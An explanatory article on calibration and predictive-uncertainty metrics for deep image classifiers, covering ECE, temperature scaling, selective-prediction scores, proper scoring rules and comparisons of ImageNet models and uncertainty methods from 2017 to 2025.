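# Saturation in calibration and predictive-uncertainty benchmarks for deep learning, and what it means for deployment

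## What calibration and predictive uncertainty are, and how they are scored

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into kinds of animal or scans into healthy and diseased. Many modern classifiers are neural networks that assign a probability to every class. Predictive uncertainty is the total uncertainty about a prediction, whatever its source. Calibration is agreement between a network's confidence and how often it is right, so that 80% of predictions made with 80% confidence are correct.

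Calibration and predictive uncertainty matter when someone has to decide whether to act on a prediction. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples. A self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors when its camera network has low confidence about obstacles ahead, and in automated diagnosis, a doctor should take over when the diagnosis network's confidence is low.

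Researchers have proposed many methods for improving uncertainty estimates, along with benchmarks to compare them. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) reimplemented nineteen methods and tested them on image classification. They concluded that benchmarks for calibration and predictive uncertainty "are starting to become saturated" and that the top performers are ready for deployment. The meaning of this conclusion depends on the scores used, which measure quite different things.

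### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one real number per class, called a logit. Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities: it exponentiates each logit and divides by the total. For $K$ classes with logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$,

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

Suppose a network outputs logits of 4, 2 and 1 for three classes. Their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The network predicts the class with the largest probability, and users read that probability, 0.84, as its confidence.

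The softmax only ensures that the outputs are positive and sum to one, which doesn't by itself make an output of 0.84 the chance of being right. The reason to interpret the outputs as probabilities comes from training. Networks are usually trained to minimize the log loss, also called cross-entropy, which is $-\log p_y$ for true class $y$. As Guo and colleagues note, the expected log loss reaches its minimum only when the outputs match the true probabilities of the classes given the input. In a network that reached this minimum, the largest probability would equal the chance that the predicted class is correct.

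Real networks train on finite data and can miss that point. Guo and colleagues describe one way this happens. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, further training can still lower the loss by raising its confidence, so its average confidence on new data rises above its accuracy.

### Expected calibration error

Write $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted class, $Y$ for the true one and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence. Perfect calibration means

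$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}.$$

Calibration in this sense is a property of groups of predictions. A single prediction with confidence 0.8 is either right or wrong, and neither outcome shows that the 0.8 was mistaken. The definition also covers only the top class. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from full calibration, a stronger condition that requires the probabilities of all classes to match the observed frequencies.

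With a finite test set, few predictions share exactly the same confidence, so there is no direct way to check the condition at each $p$. The usual workaround is to group predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare averages. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \big| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \big|,$$

where $n$ is the number of predictions, $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, and $\text{acc}$ and $\text{conf}$ are the accuracy and the average confidence within it. Zero is the best value.

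Here are ten invented predictions in order of confidence. The last column gives the accuracy over each row and all the rows above it, which we will need for the ranking scores.

| Rank | Confidence | Outcome | Accuracy so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | right | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.96 | right | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.94 | right | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.92 | wrong | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.90 | right | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.78 | right | 0.83 |
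| 7 | 0.74 | wrong | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.70 | right | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.66 | wrong | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.62 | wrong | 0.60 |

With bins of width 0.2, only two bins contain anything. The five predictions above 0.8 have an average confidence of 0.94 and an accuracy of 4/5, a gap of 0.14. The five between 0.6 and 0.8 have an average confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 2/5, a gap of 0.30. Each bin holds half the predictions, so

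$$\text{ECE} = 0.5 \times 0.14 + 0.5 \times 0.30 = 0.22.$$

Confidence exceeds accuracy in both bins, so this hypothetical network is overconfident. Its ECE depends partly on where the bin edges fall, which is one of the metric's several known flaws as an estimate.

### Temperature scaling

Post-hoc calibration adjusts a trained model's probabilities with a function fitted on held-out data, while the model itself stays frozen. Temperature scaling is the simplest widely used version. It divides all the logits by one positive number $T$ before the softmax:

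$$\hat{q} = \max_k \; \text{softmax}(\mathbf{z}/T)_k.$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. At $T = 1$ the probabilities stay the same, and as $T$ grows without limit, each class's probability approaches $1/K$. For the logits 4, 2 and 1, setting $T = 2$ lowers the confidence from 0.84 to 0.63. One chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on the held-out set.

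Dividing every logit by the same positive temperature $T$ does not change which is largest, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same. An overconfident network like the one in the table needs a $T$ above 1, but its confidence must fall by 0.30 in the lower bin and only 0.14 in the upper bin, and a single $T$ may not achieve both.

### Scores for ranking

For many uses, the order of the probabilities matters more than their exact values. If a clinic's specialist can check only one scan in five, the clinic needs the network's mistakes to be among the fifth with the lowest confidence. It doesn't matter whether the stated confidence on those scans is 0.6 or 0.3.

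Correctness AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the ordering of uncertainty scores directly. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means that every mistake ranks as more uncertain than every correct answer, while random scores would give 0.5.

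The table has four wrong and six right predictions, which makes 24 pairs of one wrong and one right prediction. Uncertainty here is one minus confidence. The mistake at 0.92 confidence is more uncertain than three of the right predictions, the mistake at 0.74 is more uncertain than five, and the mistakes at 0.66 and 0.62 are more uncertain than all six. That makes 20 correctly ordered pairs, so the AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83.

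Temperature scaling can change AUROC even though it keeps the order of the classes within each input. AUROC depends on the ranking of inputs by confidence, and with three or more classes that ranking can change. Suppose one image has logits 2 and 0 for two classes and a very low logit for the third, while another has logits 3, 0 and 0. At $T = 1$ their confidences are 0.88 and 0.91. At $T = 2$ they are 0.73 and 0.69, so the order reverses.

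AUROC does not reflect how many mistakes the model makes. Abstained prediction (also called selective prediction) takes accuracy into account as well. The model declines its most uncertain inputs and answers the rest. Coverage is the share it answers, and the accuracy-coverage curve plots accuracy on the answered inputs at every coverage. The last column of the table gives this curve, with accuracy of 1.00 at 30% coverage, 0.83 at 60% and 0.60 at full coverage. A user who needs at least 80% accuracy can read from it that coverage can be as high as 60%.

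AUAC, the area under the accuracy-coverage curve, condenses the curve into one number. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives a simple recipe for the equivalent curve of error rates: take the plain average of the error rates at coverages $1/n, 2/n, \dots, 1$. AUAC is one minus that average, or equivalently the mean of the last column:

$$\text{AUAC} = \frac{1.00 + 1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0.80 + 0.83 + 0.71 + 0.75 + 0.67 + 0.60}{10} \approx 0.81.$$

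A random ordering of the same predictions would average 0.60, the overall accuracy. Even a perfect ordering would reach only 0.89, because the four mistakes must be included as coverage rises to 100%.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that this kind of average puts too much weight on mistakes made with high confidence. The ten predictions show this effect. The AUAC is 0.19 below 1, and the mistake made at 0.92 confidence accounts for 0.11 of that gap, while the one at 0.62 accounts for 0.01. The mistake at 0.92 is included at seven of the ten coverage levels, and at the lower of those levels it makes up a larger share of the few accepted predictions.

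Their alternative averages the share of all inputs, including declined ones, that the model both accepts and gets wrong. For the ten predictions, this average is 0.14, with the same two mistakes contributing 0.07 and 0.01. The new metric substantially changed the rankings of thirteen confidence scores on five of six datasets. When methods score close together, their AUAC ranking may therefore depend partly on how AUAC weighs mistakes.

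### Two models of the stock market

A model can be very well calibrated and fail completely at ranking its correct predictions above its wrong ones, or the reverse. In *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) illustrate this with two imaginary models that predict whether a stock will rise, fall or stay level. Model A is right 95% of the time and gives every prediction, right or wrong, a confidence of 0.95. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is always 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong.

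| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.40 |
| Correctness AUROC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 1 |
| AUAC (higher is better) | 0.95 | 0.77 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated because its one confidence level matches its accuracy, but that confidence carries no information about which predictions will fail. Model B is badly calibrated, since its predictions at 0.6 confidence are always right and those at 0.4 are always wrong, a gap of 0.4 at each level. An investor who trades only when Model B's confidence is 0.6 never loses, while an investor using Model A loses on one trade in twenty.

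The AUAC row follows from the definition. Galil and colleagues report an area under the error curve of 0.12 for Model B, which implies an AUAC of 0.88, but the definition gives an area of 0.23 and so an AUAC of 0.77. Model A has the higher AUAC either way because of its accuracy. A model with no ranking ability can thus reach an AUAC of 0.95.

AUROC is not always the better score. Model A offers far more trades, as Galil and colleagues acknowledge, and an investor who can accept a 5% failure rate might well choose it. They also give the counterexample of a weather forecaster who has to issue a probability every day. The forecaster cannot abstain, so ranking the days well is of little help, and the probabilities themselves have to be accurate. They advise choosing a metric to suit the application and, where there is no particular application, looking at several.

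### Proper scoring rules

A forecaster can easily achieve perfect calibration, and therefore an ECE of zero, without making informative predictions. Bröcker (2008) points out in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that a weather forecaster who always states the long-run frequency of rain is perfectly reliable but does not help distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

A proper scoring rule is a loss for probability forecasts whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. In symbols, let $\ell(p, q)$ be the expected loss of forecast $p$ when outcomes really follow distribution $q$. The rule is proper if

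$$\ell(q, q) \le \ell(p, q) \quad \text{for all } p \text{ and } q,$$

and strictly proper if only $p = q$ achieves the minimum. The log loss is strictly proper. So is the Brier score, the squared distance between the forecast probabilities and the outcome, with the outcome coded as 1 for the true class and 0 for the others.

For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score reduces to the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.7. Forecasting 0.7 gives an expected Brier score of 0.21, while forecasting 0.9 or 0.5 gives 0.25. Absolute error is not proper. Forecasting 0.7 gives an expected absolute error of 0.42, while forecasting certain rain gives only 0.30, so the forecaster gets a better score by exaggerating. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) lists classification error as proper but not strictly proper,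 since for a yes-or-no event it depends only on which side of one half the forecast falls.

The expected value of a proper score over the data, its risk, splits into two parts. Bröcker proved this for any strictly proper score and any finite number of classes, extending a result that was well known for the Brier score. Let $f(X)$ be the predicted probabilities and let $C = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X)]$ be the actual class frequencies among inputs that receive the same prediction. Then

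$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)]}_{\text{risk}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[d(f(X), C)]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[e(C)]}_{\text{refinement error}}.$$

Here $d(p,q) = \ell(p,q) - \ell(q,q)$ is the extra loss from forecasting $p$ when the truth is $q$, and $e(q) = \ell(q,q)$ is the loss that remains with the right forecast. For the Brier score, $d$ is the squared distance between $p$ and $q$, and $e(C)$ is $\sum_k C_k(1 - C_k)$. For the log loss, $d$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and $e$ is the Shannon entropy. Calibration error is the loss from stating the wrong probabilities, and refinement error is the loss from giving the same forecast to inputs with different outcomes.

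The ten predictions can illustrate this split if each is assigned its bin's average confidence, 0.94 for the upper five and 0.70 for the lower five, as the probability that it is right. The observed accuracies are 0.8 and 0.4, and the Brier score is 0.255. Calibration error contributes 0.055, the average of $0.14^2$ and $0.30^2$, and refinement error contributes 0.200, the average of $0.8 \times 0.2$ and $0.4 \times 0.6$. Replacing the confidences with the observed accuracies would remove the calibration error and lower the score to 0.200. Replacing all ten with the overall accuracy of 0.6 would also remove the calibration error, but refinement error would rise to 0.240 because the forecasts would no longer distinguish the more accurate group from the less accurate one.

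Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) express the same split in *Rethinking Early Stopping* in terms of what recalibration can achieve. Refinement error is the lowest risk achievable by applying any function to the model's outputs, and calibration error is the model's current risk minus that minimum. Post-hoc calibration therefore can never reduce refinement error, as Berta and colleagues stress in *CalArena*, but can increase it by mapping different predictions to the same output.

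The two stock-market models are now easier to judge. Galil and colleagues give log losses of 0.23 for Model A and 0.93 for Model B, and Brier scores of 0.096 and 0.54, so Model A wins on both. Those figures cover the full three-class forecast. If the confidence is again a forecast of being right, the Brier scores are 0.0475 for Model A and 0.16 for Model B, and Model A still wins. But Model A's loss is all refinement error and Model B's is all calibration error. A function that turned 0.6 into 1 and 0.4 into 0 would bring Model B's loss to zero, whereas Model A outputs only one value and leaves a recalibrator nothing to work with. (Temperature scaling could not rescue Model B, since a single temperature moves both confidences in the same direction.)

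A proper score is a sound measure of the overall quality of a set of forecasts as issued, but the total does not show which kind of error produced it. Bröcker notes that when forecasts are unreliable, a more informative one can still score worse than a less informative one. For prediction with abstention, Traub and colleagues criticize both the Brier score and the log loss for mixing ranking with calibration.

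### What an uncertainty method adds to a network

So far the uncertainty number has been one minus the softmax confidence. The cross-entropy baseline in a benchmark is an ordinary trained network that uses this confidence with no added method. Other methods build on the same kind of network, and the trained network a method attaches to is called its backbone. If every method in a comparison has the same backbone, score differences are easier to credit to the methods, but the methods also share much of what the backbone gets right and wrong.

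Many methods produce a second-order prediction, which is a distribution over probability vectors rather than a single vector. The simplest example is an ensemble, a set of networks trained separately on the same task, whose differing outputs form the distribution. Someone deciding whether to accept or decline an input needs a single number, so a formula called an aggregator computes one from the distribution.

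Suppose an ensemble of two networks classifies photographs as cat or dog. For one photograph, both networks give each animal a probability of 0.5. For another, one network gives 0.9 for cat and the other gives 0.9 for dog. The average prediction for both photographs is 0.5 for each animal, so an aggregator that takes the entropy of the average (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are) gives 0.69 for both. An aggregator that subtracts the networks' average individual entropy from that value measures their disagreement, and gives 0 for the first photograph and 0.37 for the second. Mucsányi and colleagues tried fourteen aggregators and generally reported the best one for each method and task.

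Researchers commonly divide uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data, as when a photograph is too blurred for anyone to identify the animal. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more training data could in principle reduce it. Researchers often take disagreement within an ensemble as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, warn that splitting a prediction's entropy into aleatoric and epistemic parts is a modelling convention, and that the same variability can count as either, depending on the class of model and the input features.

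Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, such as images from a new type of scanner. It matters for every score in this section because each is computed on one particular test set. For post-hoc calibration, Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution. A temperature fitted on images from last year's scanner is therefore not guaranteed to calibrate the model on images from this year's.

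### Clustering and ceiling

A benchmark can be called "saturated" because the methods tested on it score alike (clustering) or because they score near the best possible value (a ceiling). Either can occur without the other. Twenty methods could all have an AUROC of 0.70, well below the maximum of 1, or one method could reach 0.99 while the rest score much lower.

Mucsányi and colleagues report both clustering and a ceiling. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, most methods cluster within an AUAC range of 0.03, and all but one exceed 0.91. Whether these scores are also at a ceiling depends on the highest AUAC possible given the networks' accuracy (0.785 for the baseline). On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, all methods except that same one exceed 0.99, close to the ceiling of 1. Mucsányi and colleagues attribute this largely to the networks' very high accuracy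 on this easier dataset. As with Model A, a high AUAC there is weak evidence of good ranking.

When a benchmark is at its true ceiling, it can't show further improvement, and the sensible step is to find a harder one. When methods cluster well below the ceiling, improvement is still possible, and their similar scores need an explanation. The methods may all miss the same information, their shared backbone may keep their scores similar, or the score may be insensitive to how they differ. Clustering is a reasonable argument for choosing the method that needs the least compute. Whether that method is good enough to deploy depends on how many mistakes are acceptable at the coverage the application needs.

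## Comparisons of trained image classifiers, from 2017 to 523 ImageNet models

In 2017, 2021 and 2023, researchers compared the softmax confidence of many image classifiers, a simple way to see how much networks differ in predictive uncertainty. The 2017 comparison found that modern networks were badly overconfident. By 2021, some of the newest ones were well calibrated. A much larger comparison in 2023 found that networks differed widely in how well their confidence ranked correct predictions above mistakes.

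### The overconfident networks of 2017

Researchers found in 2005 that neural networks usually gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. Guo and colleagues showed that this no longer held. They trained a five-layer LeNet, designed in 1998, and a 110-layer ResNet, designed in 2016, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was far higher than its accuracy.

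They then tested other networks on images and text, and typically found an ECE between 0.04 and 0.10. These are some of their image results, measured with 15 bins.

| Dataset | Network (layers) | ECE before temperature scaling | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet (5) | 0.049 | 0.020 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet (40) | 0.104 | 0.012 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet (32) | 0.150 | 0.023 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet (110) | 0.165 | 0.013 |
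| ImageNet | ResNet (152) | 0.055 | 0.019 |
| ImageNet | DenseNet (161) | 0.063 | 0.020 |

A single fitted temperature removed most of the error and left the 110-layer ResNet better calibrated than LeNet. More flexible corrections did no better on images. Vector scaling, which gives each class its own multiplier, fitted nearly the same multiplier for every class. Matrix scaling, which lets every logit influence every other, overfitted the held-out data and raised the ResNet's ECE to 0.255. Guo and colleagues concluded that miscalibration is "intrinsically low dimensional", meaning that most of it was general overconfidence that one number could correct.

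To look for causes, they varied one design feature at a time. Making a ResNet deeper or wider raised its ECE even where its error rate fell. Batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network to make training easier, slightly improved a six-layer network's accuracy but worsened its calibration. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, improved calibration, and strengthening the penalty continued to help well past the point of best accuracy.

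The training curves suggest how accuracy improved while calibration worsened. Late in the training of one ResNet, the network's predicted probabilities got worse, as measured by log loss on test images, while its error rate fell from 29% to 27%. Guo and colleagues did not claim to have established the causes, and their experiments on depth and width used only ResNets on CIFAR-100. Still, the results suggested that calibration would keep getting worse as networks grew larger and more accurate.

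### Networks without convolutions

The image classifiers in that comparison were all convolutional. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, so its early layers combine only neighbouring pixels. By 2021, competitive alternatives included the Vision Transformer (ViT) and MLP-Mixer. ViT cuts an image into patches and processes them with a transformer, a design first built for language. MLP-Mixer also works on patches but uses only fully connected layers.

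*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that the trend had not continued. ViT and MLP-Mixer were among the most accurate and best calibrated networks on ImageNet. A ViT with 80.6% accuracy had an ECE of 0.010, and a larger one with 88.2% accuracy had an ECE of 0.017. Both figures are lower than Guo and colleagues' ImageNet networks achieved even after temperature scaling.

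Size did not explain the difference. Within most families, larger networks were still somewhat worse calibrated, consistent with the 2017 results. But at any given accuracy, ViTs were better calibrated than BiT networks, a family of large pretrained ResNets, and no change in a BiT network's size closed that gap.

The amount of pretraining data did not explain it either. Minderer and colleagues compared BiT networks pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, the smallest network's ECE was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. A larger network's ECE was 0.0272, 0.0311 and 0.0236, so more data did not consistently raise or lower it. Pretraining for longer made networks more accurate but slightly worse calibrated.

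After ruling out these two explanations, Minderer and colleagues speculated that the cause was architecture, particularly the assumption built into convolutional networks that nearby pixels belong together. This argument by elimination leaves out other differences between the families, such as how their designers altered the training images. Later results also gave reasons to doubt their explanation.

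They also found that the apparent link between accuracy and calibration can reverse with the number of bins. Among BiT networks after temperature scaling, the more accurate ones had higher ECE with 15 bins but lower ECE with 5,000. With 5,000 bins, each bin holds only 8 images. If the true accuracy in such a bin is 75%, the measured accuracy will be off by about 12 percentage points on average by chance, and ECE counts that error as miscalibration. With 15 bins of 2,667 images, the average error is under 1 point. Chance errors are larger when accuracy is near 50% than when it is near 100%, so very small bins raise the ECE of less accurate networks more. The comparison between families is more reliable, because the Brier score and the log loss gave much the same result.

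Minderer and colleagues then considered how a user should choose between a more accurate network and a better calibrated one. They assigned one penalty to a wrong answer and another to declining an image. Of two BiT networks, the larger had an error rate 0.08 lower and an ECE 0.009 higher. It had the lower penalty at every abstention rate up to 70%, and they advised choosing the most accurate network available in such cases. But this is weak evidence that calibration matters less than accuracy. At a fixed abstention rate, confidence only determines which images the network declines, so the penalty depends on accuracy and on how confidence ranks the images. Halving every confidence value would ruin the calibration without changing the penalty.

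### 523 ImageNet classifiers

Galil and colleagues measured ranking directly and on a much larger scale, using 523 trained ImageNet classifiers from the public libraries Torchvision and timm. They used each network's softmax confidence as its score and measured ECE, AUROC, and the highest coverage at which the network could reach a required accuracy.

ViT-L/16-384, a large Vision Transformer, had the best AUROC, 0.885. A ViT reached 99% accuracy at 47% coverage and 95% at 80% coverage. On 1,000 photographs, that means about 5 mistakes in 470 answers, or 40 in 800. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large convolutional network, had the lowest AUROC, 0.77, and could not reach either accuracy at any coverage.

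Overall accuracy would not have revealed this problem. EfficientNet-V2-XL had higher overall accuracy and a higher AUAC than ViT-B/32-SAM, a smaller network. But the smaller network exceeded 95% accuracy at every coverage below 50%, so it was the better choice for a user who needed that accuracy and could decline half the images.

These results support the claim that the best available networks are good at selective prediction, but scores varied between networks. AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.88, with a median of 0.85, and only ViTs exceeded 30% coverage at 99% accuracy. The clustering that Mucsányi and colleagues reported a year later is compatible with this variation, since they applied different uncertainty methods to the same kind of network.

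Some of the differences came from training. Galil and colleagues compared pairs of networks that were identical except for one technique, and distillation helped most. In distillation, a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network, in addition to or instead of the original labels. Distillation almost always improved AUROC and usually improved ECE, even when the teacher was much worse than the student on both. They could not explain why. When the teacher was an unpruned version of the same network, distillation tended to improve only one of the two measures.

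Temperature scaling also improved AUROC for most networks, since changing the temperature can reorder inputs. AUROC tended to improve for networks with a fitted temperature below 1, which raised their confidence, and to worsen for those with a temperature above 1. Temperature scaling sometimes increased ECE, because the temperature that minimizes log loss does not always minimize ECE.

The larger sample also complicated the earlier findings about accuracy. Across all 523 networks, accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.03 with AUROC and close to zero with ECE. Within families the correlations were often strong, but they were positive in some families and negative in others. In this table, a positive number means that a family's more accurate members were better at ranking or better calibrated.

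| Family | Networks | Accuracy and ranking (AUROC) | Accuracy and calibration (negative ECE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, successful training recipes | 31 | 0.84 | −0.17 |
| XCiT | 28 | −0.68 | 0.89 |
| XCiT, distilled | 28 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 15 | −0.70 | −0.45 |
| NFNet | 13 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| DLA | 10 | 0.64 | −0.90 |

More accurate DLA networks had better ranking but worse calibration. XCiT networks showed the reverse, and distilled XCiT networks followed neither pattern. A study of only one of these families could have found almost any relationship between accuracy and uncertainty, which is a good reason not to generalize from the ResNets of 2017. Some of the other families in the full comparison are too small to be informative, because with only four networks, a perfect correlation in either direction arises by chance one time in twelve.

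Differences among the ViTs suggest that architecture alone does not explain good calibration. Some training recipes produced ViTs that beat every other kind of network, while others produced unremarkable ones. Pretraining did not explain the difference, since one successful recipe used none. Galil and colleagues' remaining candidate was batch size, the number of images per training step, which was 4,096 in the successful recipes and 2,048 or less in the others. They acknowledged that a twofold difference seemed too small to explain such large gaps.

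They thought advanced image augmentation was an unlikely explanation, because some of the successful recipes did not use it. Augmentation therefore wasn't the source of the success, but it could still have harmed the other networks. All four unsuccessful recipes in their table use CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another and mixes their labels in proportion, and none of the three successful ones do. CutMix therefore separates the two groups as well as batch size does, though the recipes also differ in other ways and are too few to establish the cause.

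### A repairable score

A network's AUROC may be low because its outputs lack the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones, or because they contain it in a form that softmax confidence doesn't capture. To test these explanations, Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, took 84 trained ImageNet classifiers, including several that Galil and colleagues had singled out. They tried more than twenty ways of computing confidence from the logits, without changing the networks or their predictions. For each network, they tuned the scores on 5,000 images and tested them on 45,000.

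Because the 84 networks differ in accuracy, they needed a measure that accounts for it. Let AURC be the area under the error-coverage curve (one minus AUAC), let AURC* be its value if the same predictions were in perfect order, and let $R$ be the overall error rate. Their normalized area is

$$\text{NAURC} = \frac{\text{AURC} - \text{AURC}^*}{R - \text{AURC}^*}.$$

The normalized area is 0 for a perfect ordering and 1 for a random one. The ten invented predictions from the previous section have an AURC of 0.19, a perfect-order value of 0.11 and an error rate of 0.40, so their normalized area is about 0.26.

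EfficientNet-V2-XL had a normalized area of 0.44 with its softmax confidence. Its error rate never fell below 5%, and at low coverage the error rate rose as the network declined more images, so the network was wrong more often on its most confident answers than on slightly less confident ones. The best replacement score reduced the normalized area to 0.17, raised AUROC from 0.773 to 0.874, and let the network reach a 2% error rate at 55% coverage. ViT-L/16-384 reaches that error rate at 62% coverage with its ordinary softmax confidence.

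The replacement score subtracts the average logit $\mu$ from every logit, then divides the largest result by a measure of the overall size of the logits:

$$g(\mathbf{z}) = \frac{\max_k z_k - \mu}{\left( \sum_{j} |z_j - \mu|^p \right)^{1/p}}.$$

The exponent $p$ is the only number to tune, and a higher value gives the largest logits more weight. Fewer than 500 labelled ImageNet images were enough to choose it well.

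Suppose a network gives one photograph a probability of 0.60 for "beagle" and spreads the remaining 0.40 evenly over 999 other classes. It gives a second photograph 0.65 for "beagle" and 0.35 for "basset hound". Softmax confidence ranks the second prediction as more likely to be correct. But if the network tends to spread probability over classes that the image gives no evidence for, the first prediction may be more likely to be correct, because no other class has a probability close to that of "beagle". The gap between the two largest logits is about 7.3 for the first photograph and 0.6 for the second, so a score based on that gap reverses the ranking.

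Cattelan and Silva found this kind of scatter in real networks. In one smaller EfficientNet, the roughly 900 lowest-ranked classes together had about twice the weight of the runner-up in the softmax calculation, but only about one fortieth of its weight in the replacement score. For EfficientNet-V2-XL, using the gap between the two largest logits, with no tuning, raised AUROC to 0.860, while an ordinary temperature fitted to the log loss raised it only to 0.811.

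Of the 84 networks, 58 improved noticeably and 26 did not, though this proportion may not be typical because the sample deliberately included known failures. In VGG16, an older convolutional network, the softmax confidence already had an AUROC of 0.866. No alternative score raised it meaningfully, and the gap between the two largest logits lowered it to 0.848. Anyone using a replacement score therefore needs to compare it with the softmax confidence on held-out data and keep whichever works better.

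After this repair, the networks ranked almost exactly the same by area under the error-coverage curve, or by coverage at a required accuracy, as they did by accuracy. Much of the spread that Galil and colleagues had found therefore came from the way softmax turns logits into confidence, and networks of similar accuracy had similarly useful information in their logits. This is a form of clustering, but it doesn't establish a ceiling, since even the repaired EfficientNet-V2-XL was some distance from a perfect ordering of its predictions by confidence.

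The choice of score also affects a result about Monte Carlo dropout, an uncertainty method that runs a network many times with random parts switched off. Galil and colleagues found that the method consistently lowered AUROC, for instance from 0.866 to 0.850 in VGG16 without batch normalization. But they also changed the score from the largest probability to the entropy of the average prediction. Cattelan and Silva found that using entropy without dropout lowered VGG16's AUROC from 0.866 to 0.856, so the change of score may account for more than half of the drop.

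Cattelan and Silva found that highly confident networks tended to rank their mistakes well, and that the networks that benefited from repair tended to be underconfident. They had expected overconfidence to cause poor ranking. Their results agree with Galil and colleagues' finding that temperatures below 1 helped AUROC, and mean that the overconfidence found in 2017, though bad for calibration, was not necessarily bad for prediction with abstention.

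They suspected training techniques that replace definite labels with softer ones. Label smoothing trains a network to give the correct class somewhat less than full probability and share the rest among the other classes. Mixup blends pairs of images and their labels, and CutMix softens labels in a similar way. But label smoothing alone cannot explain the difference between the good and mediocre ViTs, because Galil and colleagues list it for all three successful recipes.

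### Underconfidence in later networks

Underconfidence appeared again in networks designed around 2022. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three of them (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with an older ResNet, ViT and Swin Transformer. On ImageNet, the newer networks were more accurate but worse calibrated, and their confidence was too low. ConvNeXt had 86.2% accuracy and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for the ViT.

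Hekler and colleagues present this as a reversal of the 2021 findings, but it holds only for the networks' original probabilities. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and the ViT's to 0.021, so the newer network was both more accurate and slightly better calibrated. As in 2017, a single temperature could correct most of the miscalibration, though these networks were underconfident rather than overconfident. Two more flexible methods, isotonic regression and spline calibration, did even better on ImageNet.

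ConvNeXt is convolutional, while BEiT and EVA are transformers, so convolutions do not explain their shared underconfidence. Hekler and colleagues list architecture, pretraining data, augmentation and regularization as possible causes but did not try to separate their effects. They tested only one trained version of each design on ImageNet, which makes it hard to attribute the result to a whole generation of networks.

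They also retrained four of the designs on medical images: breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and retinal scans. On all four datasets, the convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the transformers, ViT and BEiT. The breast dataset has only 780 images, so its ECE estimates are noisy, but the retinal one has more than 109,000. On three of the four datasets, post-hoc calibration helped less than it had on ImageNet, and temperature scaling was more reliable than the flexible methods that had outperformed it on ImageNet. A hospital that relied on the ImageNet results alone could easily have chosen the wrong network and calibration method.

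## The test of nineteen uncertainty methods on one ResNet-50

Galil and colleagues compared hundreds of networks, mostly with one uncertainty score, the softmax confidence. Mucsányi and colleagues instead compared many uncertainty methods on one kind of network. They mainly asked whether any method could estimate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately. The claim that predictive benchmarks are becoming saturated comes from the same experiments, but it takes up only a small part of their paper.

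### The set-up

They started from a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, already trained on ImageNet. For each method, they trained it for another 50 passes through the ImageNet training images, unless the method is applied to a finished network. Without any of the methods, the network's accuracy was 0.785.

Mucsányi and colleagues used an automated search to try ten combinations of learning rate and weight decay for each method, and kept the one with the best correctness AUROC on validation images. They then ran the chosen settings with five random seeds. All this took about 1.5 years of computing time on a consumer graphics card.

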